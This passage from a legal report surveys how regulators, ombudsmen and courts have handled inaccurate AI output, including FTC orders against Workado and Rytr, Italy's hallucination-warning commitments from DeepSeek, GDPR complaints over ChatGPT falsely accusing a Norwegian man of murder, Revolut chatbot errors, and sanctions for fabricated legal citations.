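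The two figures differ because accuracy also counts the human texts that the model classified correctly. If both figures come from the same test, and it used equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model recognised about 96 percent of the human texts. It would rarely have accused an honest writer but would have missed almost half of the AI texts. An FTC press release mistakenly gave 53 percent, the share of AI texts the model caught, as the tool's accuracy on general content.

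Workado did not have to pay anything. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires it to notify its subscribers and to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products detect AI content. The company must also keep its test data, any documents on why those data suit how customers use the product, and records of how it kept training texts out of the test, since a model can score well on texts it has already seen. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, so Workado may still test its own product.

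The case shows that companies deploying a model they bought or borrowed cannot simply repeat the developer's test results if their customers will use the model for something those tests didn't cover.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000 (the same threshold).

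Such a low rate is hard to prove. If it refers to errors per summary, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. Pieces had produced enough summaries for this, but the tester would have to compare each one with the patient's record. The result would also depend on which errors the company classed as severe.

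Texas attorney general Ken Paxton considered Pieces's figures "likely inaccurate". The settlement requires Pieces to explain in its marketing what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reported that Pieces must also tell hospital staff how far they should rely on its products. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles With Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) put the maximum penalty under Texas law at $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid nothing.

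Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the settlement. The settlement did not establish whether the rate was accurate, which is what a hospital would most want to know. It runs for five years, but Paxton's office can rescind it after one.

### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for texts such as emails and blog posts. One of them, introduced in April 2021, wrote customer reviews. A user entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the software produced a review that often included specific details the user had not supplied. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive other people, and that offering the template was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating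 what its product could do.

The evidence was usage figures, which appear with two dissents in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 114 had each generated more than 1,000. The agency did not identify any review that a customer had published. Rytr, which had already removed the template, settled without paying. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 16, 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, writing reviews.

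Three commissioners supported the case and two, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, opposed it. Holyoak argued that people could edit a draft into an honest review, and that even an invented detail might help. A draft about dog shampoo might remind an owner to mention that the dog had started shedding more. Ferguson argued that liability for supplying the means of deception had traditionally covered misleading sales material and inherently deceptive goods, such as mislabelled art. He thought a tool with both honest and dishonest uses was neither, and that the majority's reasoning would also make the makers of pencils and printers liable. He cited a Supreme Court ruling that Sony could lawfully sell video recorders, although some buyers used them to infringe copyright, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses.

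The dissenters had a strong point about the missing published review, since a practice is unfair only if it is at least likely to cause substantial injury. But the usage figures are hard to explain as honest reviewing. One subscriber's 10,000 drafts average about eight a day, even when spread over the whole three and a half years in which Rytr could have offered the template. The software could produce three variants at once, so this may represent fewer than three requests a day, but that is still a lot for one person reviewing honestly. The FTC would have had a much better case if it had traced some of these drafts to a shopping site.

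In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was the first set aside under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador withdrew it on December 22, 2025. The two Republicans were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

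The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the reasoning of the two dissents. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, so the original order burdened innovation without protecting anyone. It accepted that a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people, but found that the complaint had not alleged such knowledge. A company whose records show one customer drafting thousands of reviews could therefore still be liable.

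The FTC withdrew the 20-year order after 371 days. It needed no new facts or court approval, because it may set aside an order whenever it believes the public interest requires it, and it has broad discretion to decide when that is. Rytr, the only other party, agreed and gave up its right to 30 days' notice.

A formal rule on the same subject survived. In August 2024 all five commissioners had voted for a rule against fake reviews, including those generated by AI, as Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* noted. When the agency released Rytr from its order, it also wrote to companies to remind them of this rule. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interpreted the two steps as a shift in enforcement from tools that people can misuse to those who publish the fake reviews. Repealing the rule would require a public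 rulemaking, in which consumer groups and honest competitors could object.

The FTC also continued to demand evidence for AI performance claims after the change of administration. Ferguson had backed the DoNotPay case in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), and the order that released Rytr cites that case as an example of enforcement that will continue. The FTC issued the Workado order while Ferguson was chairman. It gave up only the broader idea that a company is responsible for a tool because customers could easily misuse it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expected the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

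### Whether settlements amount to a common law

Solove and Hartzog, two law professors, argued that the FTC's privacy settlements work like common law, the rules judges build up case by case. The agency had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and almost all had ended in settlements, so there were hardly any court rulings. These settlements, known as consent orders, are legally closer to contracts than to precedents, but lawyers who advised other companies studied each one closely. One of them, Chris Wolf of Hogan Lovells, told the professors that companies could expect an investigation if their conduct was similar to that in an earlier order. Solove and Hartzog also found that the orders had built on one another and that their general standards had gradually become more specific.

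The AI orders show a little of this development. DoNotPay's order requires adequate evidence, which it defines in general terms. Workado's, issued seven months later, uses nearly the same definition but adds a list of the records a company should keep about its tests. Two orders are too few to establish a trend, and Workado's may include the list only because the company had advertised a number. Lawyers read the orders closely, but that is limited evidence of what their clients then do.

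Holyoak, dissenting in the Rytr case, agrees with the professors that companies adjust their conduct to other companies' settlements, but sees this as a danger. The agency can use a settlement to advance a legal theory that a court would probably reject, and companies may then follow it anyway. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly objects that the agency's procedure differs so much from a trial that it probably leads to different rules. This is a serious objection to the Rytr order, which depended on a disputed theory. It matters less for DoNotPay and Workado, because a judge would mainly have had to decide whether the companies had evidence for their factual claims.

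Companies also settle because fighting is expensive. The FTC notice about Rytr begins with the end of a dissent from an unrelated merger case, which argues that the mere risk of an investigation can force some businesses to yield. DoNotPay, Workado and Rytr sold subscriptions for at most $50 a month. Workado and Rytr paid nothing to settle, so a trial would almost certainly have cost them more. A large AI developer might contest the same allegations and win, so settlements with small firms are weak evidence of what a court would decide. But a company of any size needs evidence for its accuracy claims.

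Other critics have complained that settlements give companies too little guidance. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* found that companies lacked clear guidelines on how to satisfy the agency. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, called for formal guidelines on the statute's separate ban on unfair competition, which the agency had also developed case by case. Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time. Another company could use the list of records in Workado's order as a checklist, so the order gives more guidance than these criticisms suggest. But it does not specify how accurate a detector must be or how large its test must be.

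The Rytr reversal is the best evidence against the comparison with common law. Courts overrule their own decisions too, but they normally wait for a new case in which someone defends the old rule, and nobody had to defend the Rytr order. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, which should slow changes of direction. But three seats were empty, so two members of the same party could reverse the order.

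States can still bring cases that the FTC no longer wants to pursue. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that the White House issued an executive order on federal pre-emption of state AI laws on December 11, 2025. But Texas relied on its general consumer protection statute in its case against Pieces and did not need an AI law. A future FTC majority could also revive the theory behind the Rytr complaint, because no court has ruled on it.

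## Complaints to European authorities and ombudsmen about false answers

A consent order against a company that oversold its AI does little for someone a chatbot has already misinformed or falsely accused. In Europe, that person can complain to a consumer authority, a data protection authority or, if a financial firm ran the chatbot, an ombudsman. These three routes have produced very different results.

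### Clearer warnings from DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer protection law. On April 2, 2025, it opened a case against DeepSeek on the basis of information it had acquired, and it named no complainant in its decision (AGCM, 2025). It was concerned that DeepSeek did not tell users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. According to *Delibera 273/25/CONS*, a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, the competition authority objected in particular to the lack of a warning about hallucinations in the chat window.

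DeepSeek replied that users already had enough information, because short notices described the answers as "for reference only". These notices were in English, even when Italian users wrote in Italian. DeepSeek also argued that no developer could eliminate hallucinations, and that it had reduced them by training on several datasets and letting its models consult outside sources. The Hangzhou court accepted similar arguments in the same month as the Italian decision. The Italian authority did not have to rule on DeepSeek's arguments, because the company offered to change its warnings.

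On December 16, 2025, the authority made DeepSeek's commitments binding and closed the case without deciding whether the company had broken the law. It published the decision on January 5, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). The new warnings, translated here from Italian, compare with the old ones as follows:

| Place | Old warning | New warning |
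|---|---|---|
| Below the box where users type, at all times | "Generated by AI, for reference only" | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" |
| Sign-up page, before the registration button | None recorded | The same warning, after a sentence accepting the terms of use and privacy policy |
| Inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only" | "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy" |

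The two warnings in the chat appear in Italian whenever the user writes in Italian. The permanent one links to the terms of use, which explain hallucinations in more detail. DeepSeek agreed to translate these terms in full. AGCM thought the new wording more effective because it included the word "always" and expressly mentioned inaccuracies. That seems right, since a reader could easily see "for reference only" as a legal formality.

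DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, further training its models on specialised questions and answers, and giving them current information from authoritative sources. The authority welcomed this but considered the warnings enough to address its concern. The decision gives no figure for how far hallucinations must fall, so a breach of this promise would be hard to prove, whereas anyone can check whether a warning banner is in the right place.

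DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments, which have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days. No user received any money. The new warnings may make it harder for users who seek compensation elsewhere to show that they reasonably relied on DeepSeek's answers.

Two Italian regulators disagreed about what kind of service DeepSeek provides. AGCOM considered the chatbot a search engine based on generative AI, which would bring it under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. AGCM replied that users have to switch on the search function, and that the chatbot also solves mathematical problems and writes poems. AGCM also entered "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google listed results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied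 that it was well and asked the same question back.

The test was simple, but it supports the view that a chatbot does more than direct users to other people's pages. German courts have disagreed on a similar question about Google's summaries. AGCOM reserved the right to act under the law it enforces, so DeepSeek could face a second investigation over the same warnings.

The competition authority has since closed two similar cases, against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives users access to several chatbots. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), a statement of April 30, all three companies have added permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows and improved the information people see before they register or pay. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it only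 provides access to other chatbots and does not combine or process their answers.

PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reported that none of the companies paid a fine. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* described the commitments as a "concrete benchmark" for adequate warnings, but so far they show only that one authority treats similar companies alike.

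### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

A warning to users does not correct a false statement about a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, also applies in Norway. Its accuracy principle requires a company to take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for. People can demand the correction of inaccurate data about themselves, but they can demand erasure only on certain grounds, for example if the company had no lawful basis for using the data. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

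noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, relied on this law in a 2024 complaint against OpenAI over a person's date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI explained that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. No decision on the complaint is publicly known.

If a company stores each person's birthday in a database field, it can correct a wrong date by changing that field, and every later search returns the new date. A language model has no such field. Training adjusts billions of numbers so that the model can predict likely text, and the same numbers contribute to answers on many other subjects. The model may also produce a plausible date without ever having encountered the person's birthday, in which case there is no wrong entry to find.

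A developer can still block questions about a person or filter the answers, but this leaves the model unchanged and may also suppress accurate information. It can give the chatbot access to current web pages, which helps only if the chatbot runs a search and finds a reliable page. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). This may correct the usual answer, but the error can return when someone words the question differently, and unrelated answers may get worse.

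These difficulties support OpenAI's position that it could not correct the birthday the way it would correct a record, but they do less to justify continuing to give users a date it knows is wrong. A filter for that one date, like the one Aesthetify used for specialist titles, would remove less of the accurate information than blocking whole prompts would. The GDPR requires only reasonable steps, so an authority would have to decide whether such a filter is enough.

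Another complaint concerned a much more damaging falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reported that the invented story also included the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. On March 20, 2025, noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle.

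Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented story counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. OpenAI might object that the story about Holmen is not personal data, but Holmen has a strong case under this test because ChatGPT gave his full name and presented the murders as fact in reply to an ordinary question. The answer could be different if someone had asked for a crime story with Holmen as the murderer.

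ChatGPT no longer repeats the accusation, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet, heise online reported. The model may therefore still produce the story when it answers without searching. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. OpenAI could easily delete a stored answer, but it could not obey an order to eliminate every inaccurate result the model might generate about anyone. An authority would probably have to limit the order to particular statements or require reasonable measures against errors.

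noyb also rejects disclaimers as a solution. One of its lawyers argued that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small notice that it may be untrue, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. The Munich court likewise rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. The Italian banners protect users, whereas Holmen is worried about what other people will believe about him. He told noyb that people think there is no smoke without fire.

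No authority has decided his complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in about November 2026, 20 months after filing. In cases that affect several countries, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority where the company has its main European establishment. At that point, noyb's log of the case showed two updates from the Norwegian authority in April and May 2025, one on June 30 from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had taken over the lead, and no later entries.

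### What British bank customers received

Eleven general web searches found two published decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service about false answers from a company's chatbot, both involving the financial app Revolut. The searches did not cover the ombudsman's own database or target ombudsmen in other countries, so there may be more.

The larger claim appears in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6062372*. In September 2025 a customer, Mr M, asked Revolut to exchange loyalty points for money, and Revolut offered him £22.38 for 1,119 points, or two pence each. Four days later the chatbot valued the same points at £1,119 and said it had processed the refund. It withdrew this within hours, but a human agent then told Mr M that the £1,119 was on its way. The next day Revolut paid him £22.38.

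Revolut had already paid £50 in compensation. The ombudsman, Richard Walker, ordered it to pay another £50 for the distress it had caused by misleading Mr M several times in one day, but refused him the £1,119. Walker aimed to put Mr M in the position he would have been in without the mistake, and a correct answer would have given him only £22.38. Walker also thought Mr M had probably realised that the figure was wrong, since he quickly asked for confirmation that the promise was contractually binding.

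The same principle helps explain why Moffatt did better against Air Canada, since Moffatt could have got the cheaper fare if the answer had been correct. Mr M's claim was more like Mr Liang's claim for the promised 100,000 yuan.

In the other decision, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5687237*, the customer did act on the false answer. Mr H wanted to spend the dollars in his Revolut account. On April 15, 2025, the company's AI assistant told him that if he did not have enough, Revolut would convert pounds to cover the rest. He then made a £30.32 purchase, and Revolut took the whole amount from his pound balance because it does not combine currencies in one payment.

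Revolut apologised and gave Mr H three months of a premium subscription, worth £23.97. He asked for a refund of the purchase and £75. The ombudsman, Caroline Davies, awarded nothing more. Mr H had received what he bought, and Davies was not persuaded by his claim that he would have paid by credit card if he had been given correct information. He had therefore not proved that relying on the chatbot cost him anything.

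Revolut admitted in both cases that it had given wrong information and did not blame the chatbot. Walker treated the chatbot's mistakes the same way as the human agent's. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6174871*, a customer whom Revolut had misinformed about savings limits complained that she was confused about whether she was dealing with a person or an automated service, but the ombudsman did not need to find out which it was. Revolut had already refunded £368.22 in lost interest, and the ombudsman approved a total of £425 for distress and inconvenience.

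A firm may also owe compensation when its chatbot gives no useful answer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4835349*, NatWest had to pay a disabled customer a total of £300, partly because its chatbot neither answered his question nor passed his complaint to a person. The sum also covered months of unanswered calls and emails. But the ombudsman does not object to chatbots in general. In *DRN-5645602*, another NatWest customer complained that the bank's chatbot, Cora, was unfit for purpose, but received nothing further because the bank had explained how to bypass it.

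In a submission to a review of AI in finance, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reported "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI", although about three-quarters of British financial firms were using it. Customers may not notice a false answer, or may accept an apology for a small one. The service cannot consider complaints about financial advice from an AI platform, so someone who lost money by following ChatGPT's investment tips would have to seek redress elsewhere.

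The service had encountered AI far more often in the complaints themselves. It estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to as many as 35 percent of responses to its initial assessments. Some submissions cited laws or earlier ombudsman decisions that did not exist.

### Time taken and results

| Dispute | Start | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's warnings | Investigation opened April 2, 2025 | Eight and a half months | Clearer warnings |
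| Wrong birth date | Complaint filed in 2024 | No known decision | OpenAI said it could only block prompts |
| Invented murders | Complaint filed March 20, 2025 | Still pending after 20 months | No order, though ChatGPT stopped repeating the story |
| Mr M's loyalty points | False answer in September 2025 | About five months at most | £100 |
| Mr H's purchase | False answer on April 15, 2025 | Less than five months | Apology and a £23.97 upgrade |

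The ombudsman's cases were quick partly because they were easy. Revolut admitted the false answers, and the only question was whether it should pay a little more. Ireland's data protection authority has to decide what the accuracy principle requires of a language model, which is a new and technical question.

That only partly explains Holmen's long wait. The doctor whom Google's AI Mode falsely described as a convicted criminal used a lawyer and obtained a court order in Aachen 27 days after he discovered the answer. The order concerned only statements about him. An Irish decision could make OpenAI change how it handles false statements about many people, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. But OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT, so an order to fine-tune the one that produced the false murder claims may come after the company has retired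 it.

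## Fabricated citations in courts and tribunals

Invented decisions like those Britain's financial ombudsman found in some submissions have also appeared in courts and tribunals in dozens of countries. These cases make up the largest group of disputes over AI output, with more than 2,300 recorded by late November 2026. The company behind the chatbot is rarely a party, so the judge has to decide what to do about the person who submitted the chatbot's text.

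Lawyers in common law countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation follows a fixed pattern of party names, a volume and a page number. A language model can produce a citation in that pattern for a decision that does not exist, and the citation looks genuine until someone checks it.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The problem became widely known through a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

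On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He penalised them for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the fake cases, not just for the original mistake.

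Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line Hicks quoted in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Castel was referring to a federal rule under which lawyers who sign a brief vouch that their position has support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

### What the database records

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because there was little data on how common the problem was. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, as Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He finds them through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes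 some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted the American entries:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| All countries | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| US entries involving self-represented people | 885 |
| US entries involving lawyers | 587 |
| US lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
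| US lawyer entries with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |

The United States accounts for 68 percent of the cases, but Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest there because court information is easier to get, so the figure does not show that American filings are worse. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list had reached 100 entries by late October. Lee, a barrister, classed 64 percent of them as involving people without lawyers and 18 percent as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Almost half came from employment tribunals or the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

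Only about a fifth of the entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database record a professional sanction. Just over a quarter record a payment, and the median payment was $3,000. Many of the others ended with a warning or an order to explain, so an entry does not mean that a court punished anyone.

The database cannot include fabricated citations that nobody noticed. It also usually misses those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge commented on them, and decisions that a tribunal never published.

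### Nine invented decisions about a loft

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided such a case, *Geismayr v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970*, on February 14, 2025, exactly a year after it had held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer. The applicants, Robert and Michelle Geismayr, had bought a condominium near a ski resort. A previous owner had built a loft in it without the approval of the owners' corporation, which later refused to approve the loft and told the Geismayrs to remove it.

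The Geismayrs, who had no lawyer, cited ten decisions in which courts had supposedly stopped owners' corporations from forcing people to remove alterations. They gave names and years but no references, and listed their source as a "Conversation with Copilot", Microsoft's chatbot. Tribunal member Peter Mennie found that nine of the ten cases did not exist. The tenth shared its name with three real decisions from 2013, none of them about unauthorised alterations.

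Mennie found that the law was "very different than what Copilot reported". He cited three 2024 tribunal decisions holding that owners cannot reasonably expect approval for work already done without permission. The Geismayrs had also known before buying the unit that the corporation had refused to approve the loft. Mennie dismissed their claim.

He did not impose a penalty or criticise the couple for using Copilot. They did not recover their tribunal fees, which is normal for a losing party. The invented cases probably made no difference to the result, since the real cases were against them. Copilot may still have encouraged them to pursue a weak claim, although the decision does not show when they consulted it.

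Moffatt had asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's own fares. The Geismayrs had also trusted a chatbot, but theirs, Copilot, belonged to neither side of the condominium dispute, and they had presented its answer as their own argument.

### A correction that kept the errors

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, came before Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate cases. In January 2026 the defendants complained to the court about made-up quotations and statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with a generative AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version.

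*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The defendants had to write to the court again. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a policy on AI use and over 200 employees who had received training. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

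The cited cases were real, so finding the problem required reading them, not just searching for their names. Errors of this kind are common. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) counted 933 matters among the 2,203 then in Charlotin's database in which someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

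A federal judge in Oregon had dealt with the opposite kind of false correction in December 2025, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The revised brief left out the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support, which the judge called a coverup. The payments came to $110,204.38, the largest sum Vaquill found for an American lawyer.

### What English judges expect of managers

In April 2025 an English judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, found five fictitious cases cited in a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. The claimant's solicitors had called them "cosmetic errors". Ritchie could not establish whether AI had produced the citations, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He did not need proof of AI use, because citing a nonexistent case is improper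 however the citation was produced.

The dispute returned in June as the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Two senior judges considered it together with fictitious citations in a claim against Qatar National Bank. They decided that the two lawyers involved should not face contempt proceedings, but they extended responsibility to law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers. These leaders must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone who uses AI understands their duties, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported. In future cases the court will ask whether they did so.

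The American Bar Association's ethics guidance similarly requires managers to set clear policies on generative AI. In *Leiske*, the firm's policy and training may have helped it avoid a sanction, but they did not stop the chair of its AI subcommittee from filing an unchecked brief.

The problem also continued in public offices after the English ruling. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer produced by an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Lawyers can therefore come across invented cases through an internet search, without using a chatbot.

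### The duty to check

Under all these decisions, anyone who files a text must check it and cannot blame the tool that wrote it. The rule also covers products made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research company Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The warning has some support, since an earlier study that Demir cites found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

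Courts often do not find out which tool was at fault. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 without establishing which of several sources had produced the errors. The Hamm court had similarly held that the cause of a false answer from the German clinic's chatbot was legally irrelevant.

The rule that lawyers are responsible for what they file is older than generative AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, compares the AI tool to a typist or a junior associate, whose mistakes are also the filing lawyer's responsibility. *Mata* is a trial court ruling and binds no other court, but it has had some influence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in 2024 and a California appeals court in 2025 quoted *Mata*'s description of fabricated citations as an abuse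 of the adversary system.

Rule-makers have begun to write the duty down. Demir describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would confirm that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and a similar one for California lawyers. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. A certificate adds little where people already vouch for a filing's contents by signing it, though it might alert those who have never read the rule.

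Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. Courts have admonished lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026). This adds work for lawyers who did not use the AI tool, and their clients may have to pay for that work.

None of these rulings decides what a developer owes people who relied on its chatbot. An insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. A court could hold OpenAI liable in such a case and still penalise the person who filed the chatbot's text.

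### From a warning to a referral

The mildest response is a reminder. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which the Seventh Circuit told a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although a dissenting judge had counted "an astonishing number" of bad citations and wanted a sanction. Fines of a few thousand dollars are common for lawyers. The next step up is often to make the lawyer pay for the time the other side spent on the fake citations. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York who had already ended a case as a sanction also ordered the lawyer responsible to pay almost $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

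The most serious penalties affect a lawyer's right to practise. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court ordered more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

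Candour makes a large difference to sanctions. The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* indicated that the lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been open about what happened. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

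The penalty can be small even when the client has a great deal to lose. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reported that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal that contained police testimony ChatGPT had invented. A fine punishes the lawyer but does not give the client a competent appeal.

### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves have the same duty to check, but courts seldom order them to pay money for breaching it. In 2025 an Alberta judge disregarded a self-represented person's false citations and ordered no costs, much as Mennie had done in the Geismayrs' case. Bloomberg Government counted at least 24 self-represented people in the United States who had received monetary sanctions since mid-2023, more than half of them since December 2025. Vaquill later found payments in 158 cases involving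 American lawyers, although lawyers account for fewer entries than self-represented people. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that false citations are often only one factor in the sanctions against self-represented people, because many of those sanctioned also bring vexatious claims.

Leniency is easy to justify where citations are difficult to check. Liu and colleagues point out that many people without lawyers do not know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to the commercial databases American lawyers would use to look them up. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers courts throughout the country, so a human rights tribunal in Ontario could expect a self-represented person to do "a simple search on CanLII". The same expectation would be less fair in the United States, where free collections have gaps and may not include every real case.

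Even when courts are lenient, someone has to look for the missing cases. In a small tribunal that is often the tribunal member, because the other side may not have a lawyer either. But Liu and colleagues warn that if courts impose heavier fines, people without lawyers may give up using AI altogether and lose the help it could give them.

### Whether small penalties deter

Courts largely agree on the rule, but not everyone follows it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity about *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption he called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Vaquill counted 4 entries involving American lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October 12.

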